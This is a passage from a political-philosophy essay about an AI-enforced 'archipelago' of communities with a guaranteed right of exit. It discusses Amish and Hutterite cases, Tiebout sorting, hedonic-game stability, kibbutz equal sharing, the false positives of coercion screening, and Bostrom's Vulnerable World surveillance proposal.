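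Eight years of school roughly meet Spinner-Halev's requirement. They probably fall short of Galston's fitness condition for someone who wants to be a nurse, though less so for a carpenter. But the exemption took away at most two years of school, and Wisconsin's law would not have given the children a diploma either, since it let everyone leave at 16. They may have lost more by missing the company of pupils who lived differently, and that company was a large part of what their parents feared.

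Sociologists who study the Amish, such as Donald Kraybill, usually estimate that about 85 per cent of children raised Amish join the church as adults. The rate varies a good deal between groups, and some of the strictest keep the most. Roughly one child in seven leaves, which shows that leaving is possible.

The Amish retention rate of 85 per cent cannot show whether those who stay are free to leave. An offer of a high-school education and a year's rent to every 18-year-old would help show this. If 5 more in every hundred then left, most of those who stay now would seem to be staying by choice, but if 40 more left, many of them were stuck. Today's rate is consistent with both outcomes. The high rates among the strictest groups are just as ambiguous, because strictness might make members more committed or less employable elsewhere.

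The Amish do let young people try the outside world before they join the church. *Consenting Adults?* (Mazie, 2005) describes rumspringa, a period starting at 16 when the church releases them from its rules for a year or more and they can try cars, alcohol and rock music. They have not yet taken baptismal vows, so those who never join generally escape the shunning that baptised members face if they leave. An enforcer might well copy this by requiring every community to provide a period when people can leave with few penalties. But trying cars and alcohol doesn't teach young people how to rent a flat or get a job, and girls may get less freedom than boys, since Econlib notes that parents monitor their daughters heavily even then.

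### What an enforcer could supply

**Transport** requires the least from a community. Bethel would lose only the members who used UniGov's free ticket or the fast travel in Tegmark's scenario. But transport doesn't help a woman who would have no money when she arrived.

**A stipend** would help her, but it is hard to set at the right level. Suppose that leaving would cost Miriam 50,000 in lost property and retraining. Her cousin Caleb, a carpenter with customers in Port Mercer, would lose only 10,000. Caleb is fond of Bethel and would give up 20,000 to stay. If the enforcer pays every leaver 10,000, Caleb stays and Miriam is 40,000 short. If it pays every leaver 50,000, Miriam can go, but Caleb would gain 40,000 by moving. That is more than Bethel is worth to him, so he leaves a town he prefers. The enforcer could pay each person only what she would lose, but then it would need information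 about what everyone in Bethel owns, earns and might earn elsewhere. A loan that leavers repay from later income would tempt Caleb less, but it would put Miriam in debt to the enforcer.

**A share of the property** would have helped the Hutterites. Suppose that Fallow has 100 members and assets of 10 million, of which 400,000 is cash. An equal share is 100,000. Fallow could pay one leaver in cash, but five in a year would cost 500,000, and it would have to sell land. The 95 who stayed would still own 9.5 million, or 100,000 each, but a farm that has sold its dairy may not survive. The enforcer could pay the leavers at once and collect the money from Fallow over ten years. This would save the dairy, but it would make the enforcer Fallow's creditor. Equal shares would also give each member a private claim on the commune, and some communes exist to abolish such claims.

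**A guaranteed place to go** requires more of the place that receives people than of the one they leave. Without it, the other help may be useless. Zucker points out that the exit models assume an open general society, which some countries lack, and she doubts that Arab citizens of Israel have one to move into. An open capital like UniGov's provides such a society, but it may suit only some of the people who leave. A devout wife who wants to escape her husband may not want to live among unbelievers, and would be better off in another town much like Bethel. The enforcer could pay such towns to take people in, and pay for the language lessons and job training the newcomers need. It could do this without sending anyone into Bethel, though Bethel might still resent it.

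**Education** takes the most from Bethel, because it has to happen before anyone has decided to leave and it reaches every child, including those who will stay. How much Bethel loses depends on what the teacher is trying to do. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* (2006) traces much of the pessimism about teaching religion in public schools to the presumption that education for autonomy must make pupils rational choosers of their beliefs. A more modest class could explain how people in Port Mercer live, work and worship without asking pupils to judge Bethel's faith. That would meet Galston's knowledge condition but perhaps not his capacity condition. A superintelligent AI teacher that could talk most 14-year-olds into leaving or staying would also have to decide how persuasive to be.

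Together these provisions create a dilemma. A guarantee of only an open gate and a ticket is enough for Caleb, but not for the woman who cannot read the notice on the embassy door or who believes that God will punish her for approaching it. A guarantee that works for her needs a teacher in her school from the age of six and somebody who knows what her parents tell her after class. If it includes money, it may also need a record of the family's finances. Human governments stay out of most households partly because inspectors are expensive, but an AI with enough machines would not have that reason to stay out.

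The enforcer can ease the dilemma by offering generous help outside the communities while intervening little inside them. Travel, loans and a choice of places to live make leaving much easier for adults and take little control away from Bethel. But they can't undo a childhood that left someone unable to use them.

### Children, dependants and people who cannot ask

An enforcer has two tasks on behalf of a six-year-old girl. It must protect her now, from violence or from an illness that her parents refuse to treat, and it must keep her later choices open by making sure that she can read and knows that other places exist. Protecting her can justify removing her from her home at once, but keeping her later choices open hardly ever could, because a child who learns to read two years late can still catch up.

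Kukathas would leave both to the community, but his own premises seem to require more. If everyone's one fundamental right is to leave, a girl who dies at six of a curable illness has lost that right completely.

Douglas's proposal to ask the child works better as she gets older. But a 14-year-old asked in front of her parents whether she wants another life may have to choose between answering honestly and staying close to her family. A private conversation would help, and so would a rule that her request leads to a hearing and a trial stay before anyone makes the move permanent.

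Parents who want to leave have a harder problem. If children must remain in the community, it can use them to keep their parents from leaving, and many mothers will stay. If children always go with the parent who leaves, then leaving becomes a way to win custody, and a father who stays in Bethel loses his daughter because his wife no longer shares his faith. A judge could decide by the child's best interests, but Bethel and Port Mercer disagree about what those are. If travel is cheap, the daughter could divide her time between the two towns, and she would learn more about other ways of life than any class could teach her. Bethel's elders would probably object to this more than to the class. Care for the old and the sick is easier to arrange. If Miriam stays only because her grandfather needs nursing, the enforcer can provide a nurse.

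Some people can never ask to leave, including people with severe intellectual disabilities, people with advanced dementia, and adults whose families keep them hidden. Fagan observes that the main theorists of exit all assume that the person with the grievance will raise it herself, and do not want a self-appointed representative to do it for her. That protects competent adults from meddling, but it leaves people who cannot ask with a right that no one can exercise. Someone from outside would have to visit them regularly, judge their care by a standard that applies to every community, and move them if their care fell short.

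Moving them could also be cruel. A man with dementia who has sung Bethel's hymns for seventy years might be frightened and lost anywhere else. People who expect to decline could record their wishes in advance, and the enforcer could follow them. For a woman who has never been able to form such a wish, the visitor would have to decide what a good life for her would be and whether Bethel is giving her one.

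## Would free movement leave communities stable and different?

An archipelago needs communities that last and stay different from one another, but free movement guarantees neither. Suppose everyone in the valley has the money to leave and somewhere to go. Each person might settle in the town that suits her best and stay there. But the towns might also keep gaining and losing members forever, or slowly become alike.

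### Three people who cannot settle down

Economists study group formation with hedonic games, models in which people divide into groups and each person cares only about who is in her own. *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures* (Bogomolnaia and Jackson, 2002) gives definitions of a stable division that differ in who can block a move. A person consents to a move if it leaves her no worse off.

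- **Nash stability:** nobody would gain by joining another group or living alone, even if every group had to admit her.
- **Individual stability:** nobody could gain by moving with the consent of the group she joins.
- **Contractual individual stability:** nobody could gain by moving with the consent of both the group she joins and the group she leaves.

Control over admission prevents some restlessness. If Ben adores Ada and she can't stand him, he will follow her from group to group for as long as every group has to take him. Once she can refuse him, both stay put. An archipelago combines free exit with control over admission, which corresponds to individual stability. But that combination does not always produce a stable division. Three people have these preferences:

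- Person 1 likes living with 2 best, then with 3, then alone, then all three together.
- Person 2 likes living with 3 best, then with 1, then alone, then all three together.
- Person 3 likes living with 1 best, then with 2, then alone, then all three together.

Start with 1 and 2 living together and 3 alone.

1. Person 2 would rather live with 3, who is glad of the company. They pair up, and 1 is alone.
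2. Person 3 would rather live with 1, who accepts. Now 2 is alone.
3. Person 1 would rather live with 2, who accepts. Now 3 is alone, which is where they started.

The three never settle, because the other possible divisions are unstable too. If all three live apart, any two gain by pairing up, and if all three live together, each would rather be alone.

If leaving also requires the consent of those left behind, whichever pair forms first is stable. When 1 and 2 live together, 2 still wants to move in with 3, but 1 would end up alone and refuses. Person 3 cannot join them, because 1 and 2 both dislike a crowd. *Contractually stable networks* (Caulier, Mauleon and Vannetelbosch, 2008) applies the same double requirement to networks of links between people and groups. In an archipelago, however, it would abolish the right of exit, because 1 could permanently stop 2 from moving in with 3 even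 though 2 and 3 both want to live together.

The stable outcome is not obviously better. In the cycle, everyone takes turns being with her favourite companion, with her second choice and alone. With the veto, person 1 stays with her favourite and person 3 stays alone permanently.

The example proves that communities may never settle even with free exit and controlled admission, but not that this is usual. It depends on a chase, in which 1 wants 2, 2 wants 3 and 3 wants 1. For instance, artists might want to live near patrons, patrons near good surgeons, and surgeons near artists. A chase is impossible if any two people value each other's company equally and each person judges a group by adding up the value of her companions. Every move that benefits the mover then raises the total value of company across all the groups. Because people can be divided up in only so many ways, the total cannot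 rise forever, and the moves must eventually end. Nozick's imaginers could perhaps escape a chase by imagining new companions, but real communities compete for people who already exist.

Moving costs can also end the chase. Suppose living with a first choice is worth 3, living with a second choice is worth 2, and living alone is worth 0. If moving costs 1.5, people living alone will still pair up, but nobody will leave a second choice for a first, because the gain of 1 is less than the cost of moving. The first pair to form therefore stays together. A free ticket like UniGov's would restart the chase.

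So some of the obstacles that make it hard for Miriam to leave Bethel also keep communities from dissolving, and removing them would probably lead to more coming and going. The enforcer might deliberately keep a small obstacle, such as a waiting period of a few months before a move becomes permanent. That would discourage people with little to gain from moving but hardly deter anyone who is miserable. People in danger would need an exemption.

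### Tiebout's towns

Economists in the 1950s thought that no market could reveal how much people wanted public goods such as parks and policing, because everyone has a reason to understate what they want and let others pay. Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, argued that moving house solves this problem for local services. A family that picks a town with good schools and high taxes shows what it is willing to pay for. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer each family can get to what it wants.

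His model rests on seven assumptions:

1. People have fixed preferences and move freely to the town that suits them best.
2. They know how the towns' taxes and services differ.
3. There are many towns.
4. Nobody has to live near a job, because everyone lives on dividends.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm another town.
6. Each town has an ideal size, at which its services cost least per resident, because something such as land is scarce.
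7. Towns below their ideal size recruit residents, towns above it try to lose some, and the rest keep their numbers steady.

Tiebout imagined a town of 13,000 whose residents want 500 yards of beach. If the beach is 600 yards long, the town can't double its population and still offer the same way of life, so latecomers have to find a similar town or accept something worse.

These assumptions described the 1950s poorly, but an AI like Tegmark's benevolent dictator would make several of them true, because people could move easily, would know the alternatives and would not need jobs. Tiebout also assumed that a town's policies stay the same whoever moves in, which would be harder to arrange. If residents vote, each newcomer slightly changes the town that attracted her. Tiebout wondered whether small towns should fix their pattern of taxes and services for this reason. A community could do this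 with a charter, but its members would then have less say in its policies.

Tiebout also considered an extreme version, with unlimited communities and services that cost the same per person in a town of any size. Each person could then be her own municipal government, which he thought made the solution trivial. Yampolskiy's personal universes come close to this. Outside this extreme case, communities hold together partly because people can afford more as a group than alone.

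In *Assessing the Importance of Tiebout Sorting* (2001), Rhode and Strumpf tested the idea against American history. In one version of their model, a resident's loss is the square of the gap between the policy she wants and the one she gets. If half a town wants to spend 10 per head on parks and half wants 30, the town spends 20 and everyone loses 100. If the two halves live in separate towns, nobody loses anything. As transport improved and moving became cheaper, more people should have separated in this way, making communities more different.

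Communities became more alike on almost every measure Rhode and Strumpf used. The difference between counties in local education spending per head, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), fell from 0.66 in 1890 to 0.25 in 1992. An index of how far counties differed in their presidential votes fell from 0.27 in 1892 to 0.17 in 1988. In a national housing survey, only 5 per cent of recent movers gave public services, including schools, as their main reason for moving, while about half named work, family or friends.

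Rhode and Strumpf concluded that other forces had overwhelmed the one Tiebout described, which could still have had some effect. American towns are also a weak test of an archipelago, because they share the same national law and much the same culture. Someone who would not move for a better library might well move to escape a ban on alcohol. State governments also came to pay a far larger share of school costs, which may have evened out local spending regardless of what residents wanted.

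Other evidence suggests that people do sort themselves, though on a smaller scale. *Tiebout Sorting and Neighborhood Stratification* (2011) uses census data to simulate cheaper commuting, and finds that neighbourhoods would become much more stratified. This is compatible with the historical decline, because Rhode and Strumpf found that most modern segregation is between neighbourhoods of the same municipality, which receive roughly the same services. People apparently care more about who lives next door than about which council governs them. That preference might be enough to produce a street where everyone keeps the Sabbath, but an archipelago is supposed to produce towns with different laws.

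### Why good local democracy can sort people badly

Movement can also stop before people have found the right towns. Miller and Page (2007), in *Complexity in Social Worlds*, imagine two towns of three people that each vote on whether to serve red or green chile at their annual picnic. In each town, two people prefer green and one prefers red, so both towns serve green. The two who like red would do better in a town of their own, but neither gains by moving, because the other town also serves green.

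Now suppose one of them moves on a whim. Her new town is then split two against two, and sooner or later it serves red. The two people there who like green move to the other town, and everyone gets the chile they like. No single move can upset this arrangement, because it wouldn't change the majority in either town.

Kollman, Miller and Page (1997) simulated a larger version of this in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*. In Miller and Page's description, each town decides eleven yes-or-no issues, and each citizen cares about some more than others. Towns choose their policies, citizens move to the town they like best, and the process repeats. Some towns hold a referendum on every issue. In others, parties compete for votes, and the town either adopts the winner's platform or blends the platforms according to each party's share of the vote.

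Referendums made people happiest when there was only one town, because the town immediately adopted the majority's view on each issue. They were the worst system when there were several towns, because every town settled on its policies within a few rounds and people stopped moving while many were still in poorly matched towns. Party competition kept changing the towns' platforms, so people kept moving and ended up among others who agreed with them.

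Kollman and colleagues compare this with simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad steps early on so that it does not stop at the first tolerable answer. The systems that sorted people well became more unstable when a town's citizens disagreed more, so the upheaval died down as like-minded people gathered. According to CoMSES's *Tiebout sorting*, an independent version of the program matches the original results "pretty well".

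So a community that responds perfectly to its present members may make the whole archipelago worse at finding everyone a suitable home. But the simulation doesn't count the harm done by upheaval, and real families would live through years of changing laws and repeated moves. An enforcer that knew what people wanted could get some of the benefit of upheaval with less disruption, by introducing the two people who like red chile and telling them about an empty site.

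### Players who moved towards punishment

Strict communities might lose members to lenient ones if people are free to leave. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested a similar situation in a laboratory experiment published in 2006. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues describe the design and repeat the experiment in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

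The original experiment had 84 players in seven sets of twelve, and each set played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, players chose between a group that allowed punishment and one that did not. Each player then received 20 tokens and could put any number into their group's common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally among the group's members. Everyone then received 20 more tokens. In the group with punishment, a player could spend one of these to remove three of another member's tokens, or give one to another member as a reward.

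Players are tempted to free-ride because, in a group of ten, each token a player puts in the pot returns only 0.16 to her. If all ten put in all 20 of their tokens, each gets 32 back. If one keeps her 20 while the others put in theirs, she ends the stage with 48.8 and they get 28.8 each. Punishment can remove the temptation. Six tokens of punishment would take 18 from her, more than the 16.8 she gained by holding back.

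Most players avoided punishment at first, and then moved towards it.

| | Group with punishment | Group without punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of players, first round | 36.9% | 63.1% |
| Share of players, last round | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, first round | 13.0 of 20 | 7.2 of 20 |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.3 of 20 | 3.2 of 20 |
| Average earnings, first round | 39.2 | 44.3 |
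| Average earnings, last round | 51.4 | 41.9 |

The abstract, quoted in Giberson (2006), describes the group without punishment as "fully depopulated", a slight overstatement, since six of the 84 players were in it at the end. The strict group also cost its members money for the first few rounds, and its advantage appeared only once enough of them were contributing. A new community with demanding rules might lose its members before it reached that point.

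Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the same experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. In five of the cities, the results met all their criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players chose the group with punishment in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw, members of that group did not earn significantly more than members of the group without punishment. The researchers warn that the result might change if punishment cost more, the groups were larger or the players came from other cultures.

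The experiment gives good reason to think that strict communities can survive free exit when their rules make life better for the people who follow them. It gives less reason to expect variety among communities. The players all wanted money, and nearly all of them ended up in the arrangement that produced more of it. Free movement will produce different communities only if people want different things. The strict group also had no power over admission and didn't need it, because punishment turned newcomers into contributors. Bethel could not rely on punishment in the same way, because fining a newcomer for missing worship would not make him believe.

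### Equal sharing among people who can leave

Fallow's members pool their earnings and divide them equally, which raises the income of those who earn less than the average. Suppose five members earn 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 thousand a year, and could earn the same elsewhere. Each receives 60 thousand and values communal life at 15 thousand a year, so staying is worth 75 thousand to each of them.

The members who earn 100 and 80 leave. The average among the other three is then 40, so staying is worth 55, and the member who earns 60 leaves too. The remaining two get 30 each, so staying is worth 45, just enough to keep the one who earns 40. Fallow has lost three of its five members and four-fifths of its income, even though all five liked it there.

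The kibbutzim that Nozick cited faced this problem for decades. The economist Ran Abramitzky found that educated and skilled members were more likely than others to leave, and that people with low earnings were more likely to want to join. The kibbutzim protected themselves by screening applicants and by owning property jointly, so members who left took little with them. Kibbutzim that were richer or had a stronger socialist ideology kept equal sharing for longer. Most kibbutzim eventually gave up full equality after the financial crisis of the 1980s.

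Common property holds a commune together because members lose it when they leave. If Fallow's houses, clinic and dairy were worth another 30 thousand a year to each member, staying would be worth 105 thousand even to the highest earner, and nobody would leave. An enforcer that let departing members take their share, as the expelled Hutterites wanted, would remove much of that reason to stay. Fallow's members could then leave more easily, but Fallow would be less likely to exist.

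Equal sharing is also a kind of insurance. At eighteen, before people know how much they will earn, many might agree to share everything for life. At thirty, those who have become surgeons will want to leave the agreement, and the others will want to hold them to it. A guaranteed right of exit lets the surgeons leave, so no eighteen-year-old can rely on the agreement. The argument for refusing to enforce a lifelong oath is still strong, but refusing harms people with bad luck, who lose this insurance.

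A similar problem affects ordinary local taxes. Econlib argues that a town that taxed businesses to pay for schools would lose them to a site a foot outside the border, and that redistribution could survive there only if those who paid still gained overall, as when an emissions tax cleans the air everyone breathes. This overstates the problem for real towns, where friends and jobs keep people in place, but it becomes more accurate as moving gets easier. *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation* finds that differences in income and the power to tax affect which towns form when places can secede, and supports the idea that more choice for people and towns can leave a majority worse off.

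The enforcer could tax rich communities to support poorer ones, since nobody can leave the framework. But the enforcer, not Fallow, would then decide how much people share.

### Do communities that mix become the same?

Communities can stay the same size and still lose what made them different. Suppose Bethel and Port Mercer have equal populations, and everyone in Bethel keeps the Sabbath but nobody in Port Mercer does. If 2 per cent of each town, chosen at random, swap places every year and keep their old habits, the gap in Sabbath observance, initially 100 percentage points, shrinks by 4 per cent a year. It halves in 17 years and falls to 13 points after 50.

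Real movers are not a random sample. If only Bethel's doubters leave and only believers arrive, movement keeps Bethel different. It also stays different if newcomers adopt local habits. The effect of movement therefore depends heavily on why people move. People who move for work, family or friends, as about half of the American movers did, will bring whatever beliefs they have. An AI that freed people from needing jobs would remove one of these reasons, and a larger share of the remaining moves might be about how people want to live.

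Ideas can also cross a border when people do not. In an essay quoted by Ramsahoye, Hanson divides the design of a utopia into its garden (how members live together), its wall (how they deal with outsiders) and its world (how the community takes part in larger-scale government). Most utopian writing is about gardens, but Bethel's way of life will not last if its wall lets in everything from Port Mercer.

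Ramsahoye sorts possible futures by how well cultures pass themselves on and how easily people and ideas cross between them.

| | Borders hard to cross | Borders easy to cross |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures pass themselves on well** | Closed societies that nobody can leave | Many lasting cultures with free movement |
| **Cultures pass themselves on badly** | Stagnation, with nothing outside to revive it | One culture everywhere |

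An archipelago aims for a future with many cultures and free movement, which Ramsahoye thinks is hard to maintain. Mountains and oceans once kept cultures apart without anyone having to guard them, as in Tibet or on North Sentinel Island, but modern transport and communications have removed most of that protection. A conquering power could impose a single culture, but one could also emerge without anyone intending it, if the ideas that spread best crowd out the others. Ramsahoye thinks even a single culture that everyone liked would be a loss, because it would leave out values that other cultures might have discovered.

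A community can protect its culture by filtering information and closing its borders, but Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of Ramsahoye's article, points out that these defences also trap people, suppress dissent and keep members from learning about anything better. If Bethel and Port Mercer cut their yearly exchange from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the gap between them would take about 173 years to halve instead of 17, but nine out of ten people who would have moved would have to stay where they are. Aggarwal thinks the archipelago can work only if the defences are selective, and he regards it as an open question whether they can be.

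A selective wall seems possible for the movement of people. Bethel can let anyone leave while choosing whom it admits, and a departure does not dilute the town's character. If the person leaving was a doubter, Bethel becomes more devout. But people who leave need another community to admit them, so communities cannot all have strict admission rules at once.

Selectively blocking ideas is much harder, because the same information that threatens Bethel's culture also makes Miriam's right of exit usable. A film about life in Port Mercer may weaken her faith, but it may also show her that women there become engineers. Filtering out only manipulation may not protect Bethel's culture, since an honest description of a more comfortable town may damage it more than propaganda would.

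Ramsahoye describes a worse possibility, in which communities use AI to shape their members so thoroughly that nobody wants to leave. They could then let anyone go, and every culture would last.

### Which communities does free exit favour?

Communities that reward people for what they contribute have an advantage in competing for skilled people. Port Mercer can offer a surgeon her full market wage, while Fallow has to persuade her to take an average one. A small commune can still survive if its members care enough about sharing, and a rich one can if people who leave forfeit their share of the property. A commune with neither wealth nor devoted members will probably lose the people it most needs.

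**Large communities** gain as well, because they can offer more jobs, friends and services. The blogger srconstantin observes that a very small group depends on voice, because one departure can destroy it while the person leaving loses very little. Anyone who threatens to leave a commune of five effectively has a veto, but one departure has almost no effect on a city of a million.

**Strict communities that keep their children** may grow fastest. Suppose that couples in Bethel have six children each and, like the Amish, keep 85 per cent of them. Each couple then raises about five adults who stay, and the town grows more than sixteenfold in three generations without converts. Port Mercer's couples might have fewer than two children each, so the town would need newcomers to stay the same size. Many might come from Bethel, which could keep supplying them and still grow.

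Bethel's 85 per cent might fall if the enforcer gave every young person an education, a loan and a place to live. But with six children per couple, the town would grow as long as it kept more than a third of them. Free exit might therefore produce a valley with a large and changing commercial city, a few committed communes, and a growing number of strict religious towns. These communities would differ, but less widely than Nozick's invitation to monks, libertines, capitalists and communists suggests.

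The mix of communities would also depend on how the enforcer set the terms of leaving. Giving leavers a share of the common property would help Port Mercer recruit Fallow's surgeons. Taxing them would help Fallow keep its surgeons, including some who wanted to go. Better schools would lead some of Bethel's children to leave. Even an enforcer that never told any community how to live would have to choose these terms, and some ways of life would survive or disappear because of its choice.

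## What would the enforcer have to watch and forbid?

To apply any terms it sets for leaving, the enforcer needs to know things about the person who wants to leave. Suppose Nora, who is 19 and grew up in Fallow, asks to leave. Fallow paid for her to train as an electrician, and at 16 she promised six years of work in return. She has done one. The commune says she still owes it five, and that a building firm in Port Mercer is luring her away with a signing bonus.

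### One exit claim, step by step

| Question | What the enforcer must find out | What it must decide | Does the decision judge Fallow's way of life? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wish her own? | Who has talked to her, what they promised, whether anyone threatened her | When persuasion becomes deceit or pressure | Partly, since Fallow teaches children to distrust private ambition |
| Is the debt valid? | What she promised and what the training cost | What a community may charge a member for | Yes |
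| What may she take? | Who made, bought or gave her the things she uses | Whether common ownership binds someone who is leaving | Yes |
| May her family contact her? | What they say and whether she wants to hear it | When pleading becomes harassment | Partly, since Fallow treats a departure as everyone's business |
| Did anyone suffer for helping her? | How Fallow treated her friends and relatives before and after | Whether a change was a punishment | Only if Fallow's ordinary discipline is itself in question |

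The firm's offer is the easiest thing to check. If its recruiter lied about the pay, he broke the framework's rule against tricking people into joining. Otherwise, Fallow has lost to a better offer. It is harder to say how far Nora's wish to leave is her own, because an interview in Fallow's dining hall would favour staying and one in the firm's office would favour leaving. The enforcer could lodge her in a guest house outside both towns for two weeks, then ask whether she still wants to leave. It would not have to trace where the wish came from. Even this burdens Nora more than her friends, who don't have to prove that they really want to stay.

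A guaranteed right of exit means Fallow can't force Nora to stay and do the work she owes, but the enforcer could convert that debt into money. Suppose her training cost 30,000, her year of work has paid off 5,000, and she can repay 2,500 a year from her wages in Port Mercer. She would pay off the remaining 25,000 in ten years. But Fallow might then bill her for her upbringing too, at 8,000 a year for 18 years, which would take her nearly 58 more years to repay. So the enforcer has to decide what a community may charge for. If it allows charges for training but not for upbringing, it treats only the training as a debt. Fallow's members don't make that distinction, because they regard everything they do for one another as part of a single lifelong exchange. If it allows neither charge, Fallow might stop training its young people.

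Nora also wants the violin her grandmother gave her, which in Fallow belongs to everyone. Bankruptcy laws in many countries let debtors keep their clothes, their tools and a few household goods however much they owe, and the enforcer could adopt a similar list for people who leave. This would still override Fallow's common ownership, but only for a few belongings such as the violin.

After Nora leaves, she can choose whose letters to open. Until then she eats breakfast with her mother, and the enforcer would have to listen to their conversations to tell her mother's grief from a threat. It could instead rely on what Nora reports, which would protect the family's privacy but miss any threat she is too frightened to mention.

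A week after Nora's request, Fallow moves her brother from the music workshop to the night shift and says it was his turn. To check this, the enforcer needs to know how the rota worked before she asked, so somebody must have kept records on people who had made no claim. The enforcer could instead presume that if life gets worse for a leaver's relatives, it is retaliation unless Fallow proves otherwise. That takes less watching, but for a while Fallow would find it hard to discipline her brother even if he stole.

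### Waiting for people to ask, or searching for them

An enforcer that only answers requests like Nora's needs little more than an office, a telephone line and some visiting staff, and it leaves most households alone. But it misses everyone who doesn't ask because they are afraid, confined or unaware that they can.

The enforcer could search for these people by screening the whole population for signs of coercion. In an invented example, 100,000 of 10 million people, or 1 per cent, live under coercion, and the screen correctly classifies 95 per cent of them and 95 per cent of everyone else.

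| | Coerced | Not coerced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95,000 | 495,000 | 590,000 |
| Not flagged | 5,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,410,000 |

Only about 16 per cent of the people the enforcer flags are under coercion. There are 99 free people for every coerced one, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alarms.

If a second check of the same quality made mistakes unrelated to the first's, running it on everyone flagged would leave 90,250 correct flags and 24,750 wrong ones, raising the share of correct flags to 78 per cent. But the two checks' mistakes would probably be related. A woman in Bethel who covers her hair, defers to her husband and never travels alone may seem coerced however many times the enforcer checks. If a tenth of the population lived in strict communities and half of the first check's 495,000 wrong flags fell on them, about a quarter of their members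 would be wrongly flagged.

A superintelligence might build a screen for coercion that is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and then 91 per cent of its flags would be correct. But nobody can measure its accuracy until somebody decides what counts as coercion, and Bethel and Port Mercer would disagree about that.

Whether this many false flags is acceptable also depends on what follows a flag. Reaching 95,000 people may justify 495,000 unnecessary private talks with a visitor, but not 495,000 unnecessary visits from armed officers.

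The enforcer could avoid guessing who wants to leave by asking every adult in a short private interview once a year. Because everyone would attend, attending wouldn't reveal a wish to leave. This would still miss people whose families had kept them off the register, and people who had learned to answer no.

### The case for watching everyone

Mistakes about coercion mostly harm people one at a time, but a single community with a powerful enough weapon could harm all the others at once. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and technologies can't be uninvented.

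His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually produce a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no authority reliably solves global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

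Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not keep the method secret or confiscate all the glass. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would want to destroy a city, which would mean thousands of people ready to try.

Bostrom argues that only extremely effective preventive policing could stabilise such a world. In his sketch of how this might work, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. Software interprets the recordings in real time and passes anything suspicious to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. He calculates that it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the price fell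 to about 140 dollars per person a year.

An archipelago would be unusually exposed to this danger because it exists to keep people's motives varied. Bostrom considers making them less varied as another remedy, though he thinks this would be difficult. An archipelago also gives small groups of like-minded people a territory and a right to run their own affairs. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that in the 1980s and 1990s sought weapons to kill nearly all humans. From outside, such a group might look much like Bethel. In Bostrom's pandemic example, a state that refused to monitor its citizens out of respect for their privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community", and the same reasoning would apply to a town that refused.

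Finding would-be destroyers is far harder than finding coerced people. If one person in a million is a plotter, a population of 10 million includes ten. The 95 per cent screen would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 500,000 innocent people. Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even achieving that ratio would require a screen that wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000.

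Several critics reject the premises. The essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want a global catastrophe, which is reassuring if causing one takes a large team, but much less so if one person can do it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes the rough opposite of Bostrom's view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make our extinction near-inevitable, even without stronger policing. He thinks that many technology enthusiasts take this for granted, and that no ordinary experiment could settle the matter.

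The number of plotters may also depend on how closely the enforcer watches. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises some of the people who live under it. He names the effect after the astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. If surveillance moved towards totalitarianism, it could produce more of the people it was meant to catch. A novel is weak evidence for this, and Ćirković calls for more research, but the mechanism is plausible enough that an enforcer would have to weigh the risk.

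Bostrom also concedes that an intolerant majority could use surveillance to impose its views everywhere, and that people who think everything they say is recorded may become blandly conventional. That conformity would damage an archipelago even if the enforcer never punished anybody, because communities whose members guard their words would grow more alike.

A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that Bostrom does not recommend mass surveillance outright and considers it necessary only for a certain kind of black ball. An example is a pathogen with which one person could kill billions. This is a fair reading, since Bostrom's paper gives no overall verdict. But Bostrom also warns that the first attack might come only days after the discovery, which is too soon to build a surveillance system. One could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off,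 though he accepts that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on.

### Smoke, rival AIs, propaganda and simulated minds

How closely the enforcer must watch an activity depends on how long it takes, how visible it is, and whether anyone can tell it apart from harmless behaviour. Pollution is easy to monitor in all three respects. Port Mercer's smoke builds up slowly, and the enforcer can measure it from outside and fine the city afterwards. Bostrom notes that it is tolerable if a few polluters escape enforcement.

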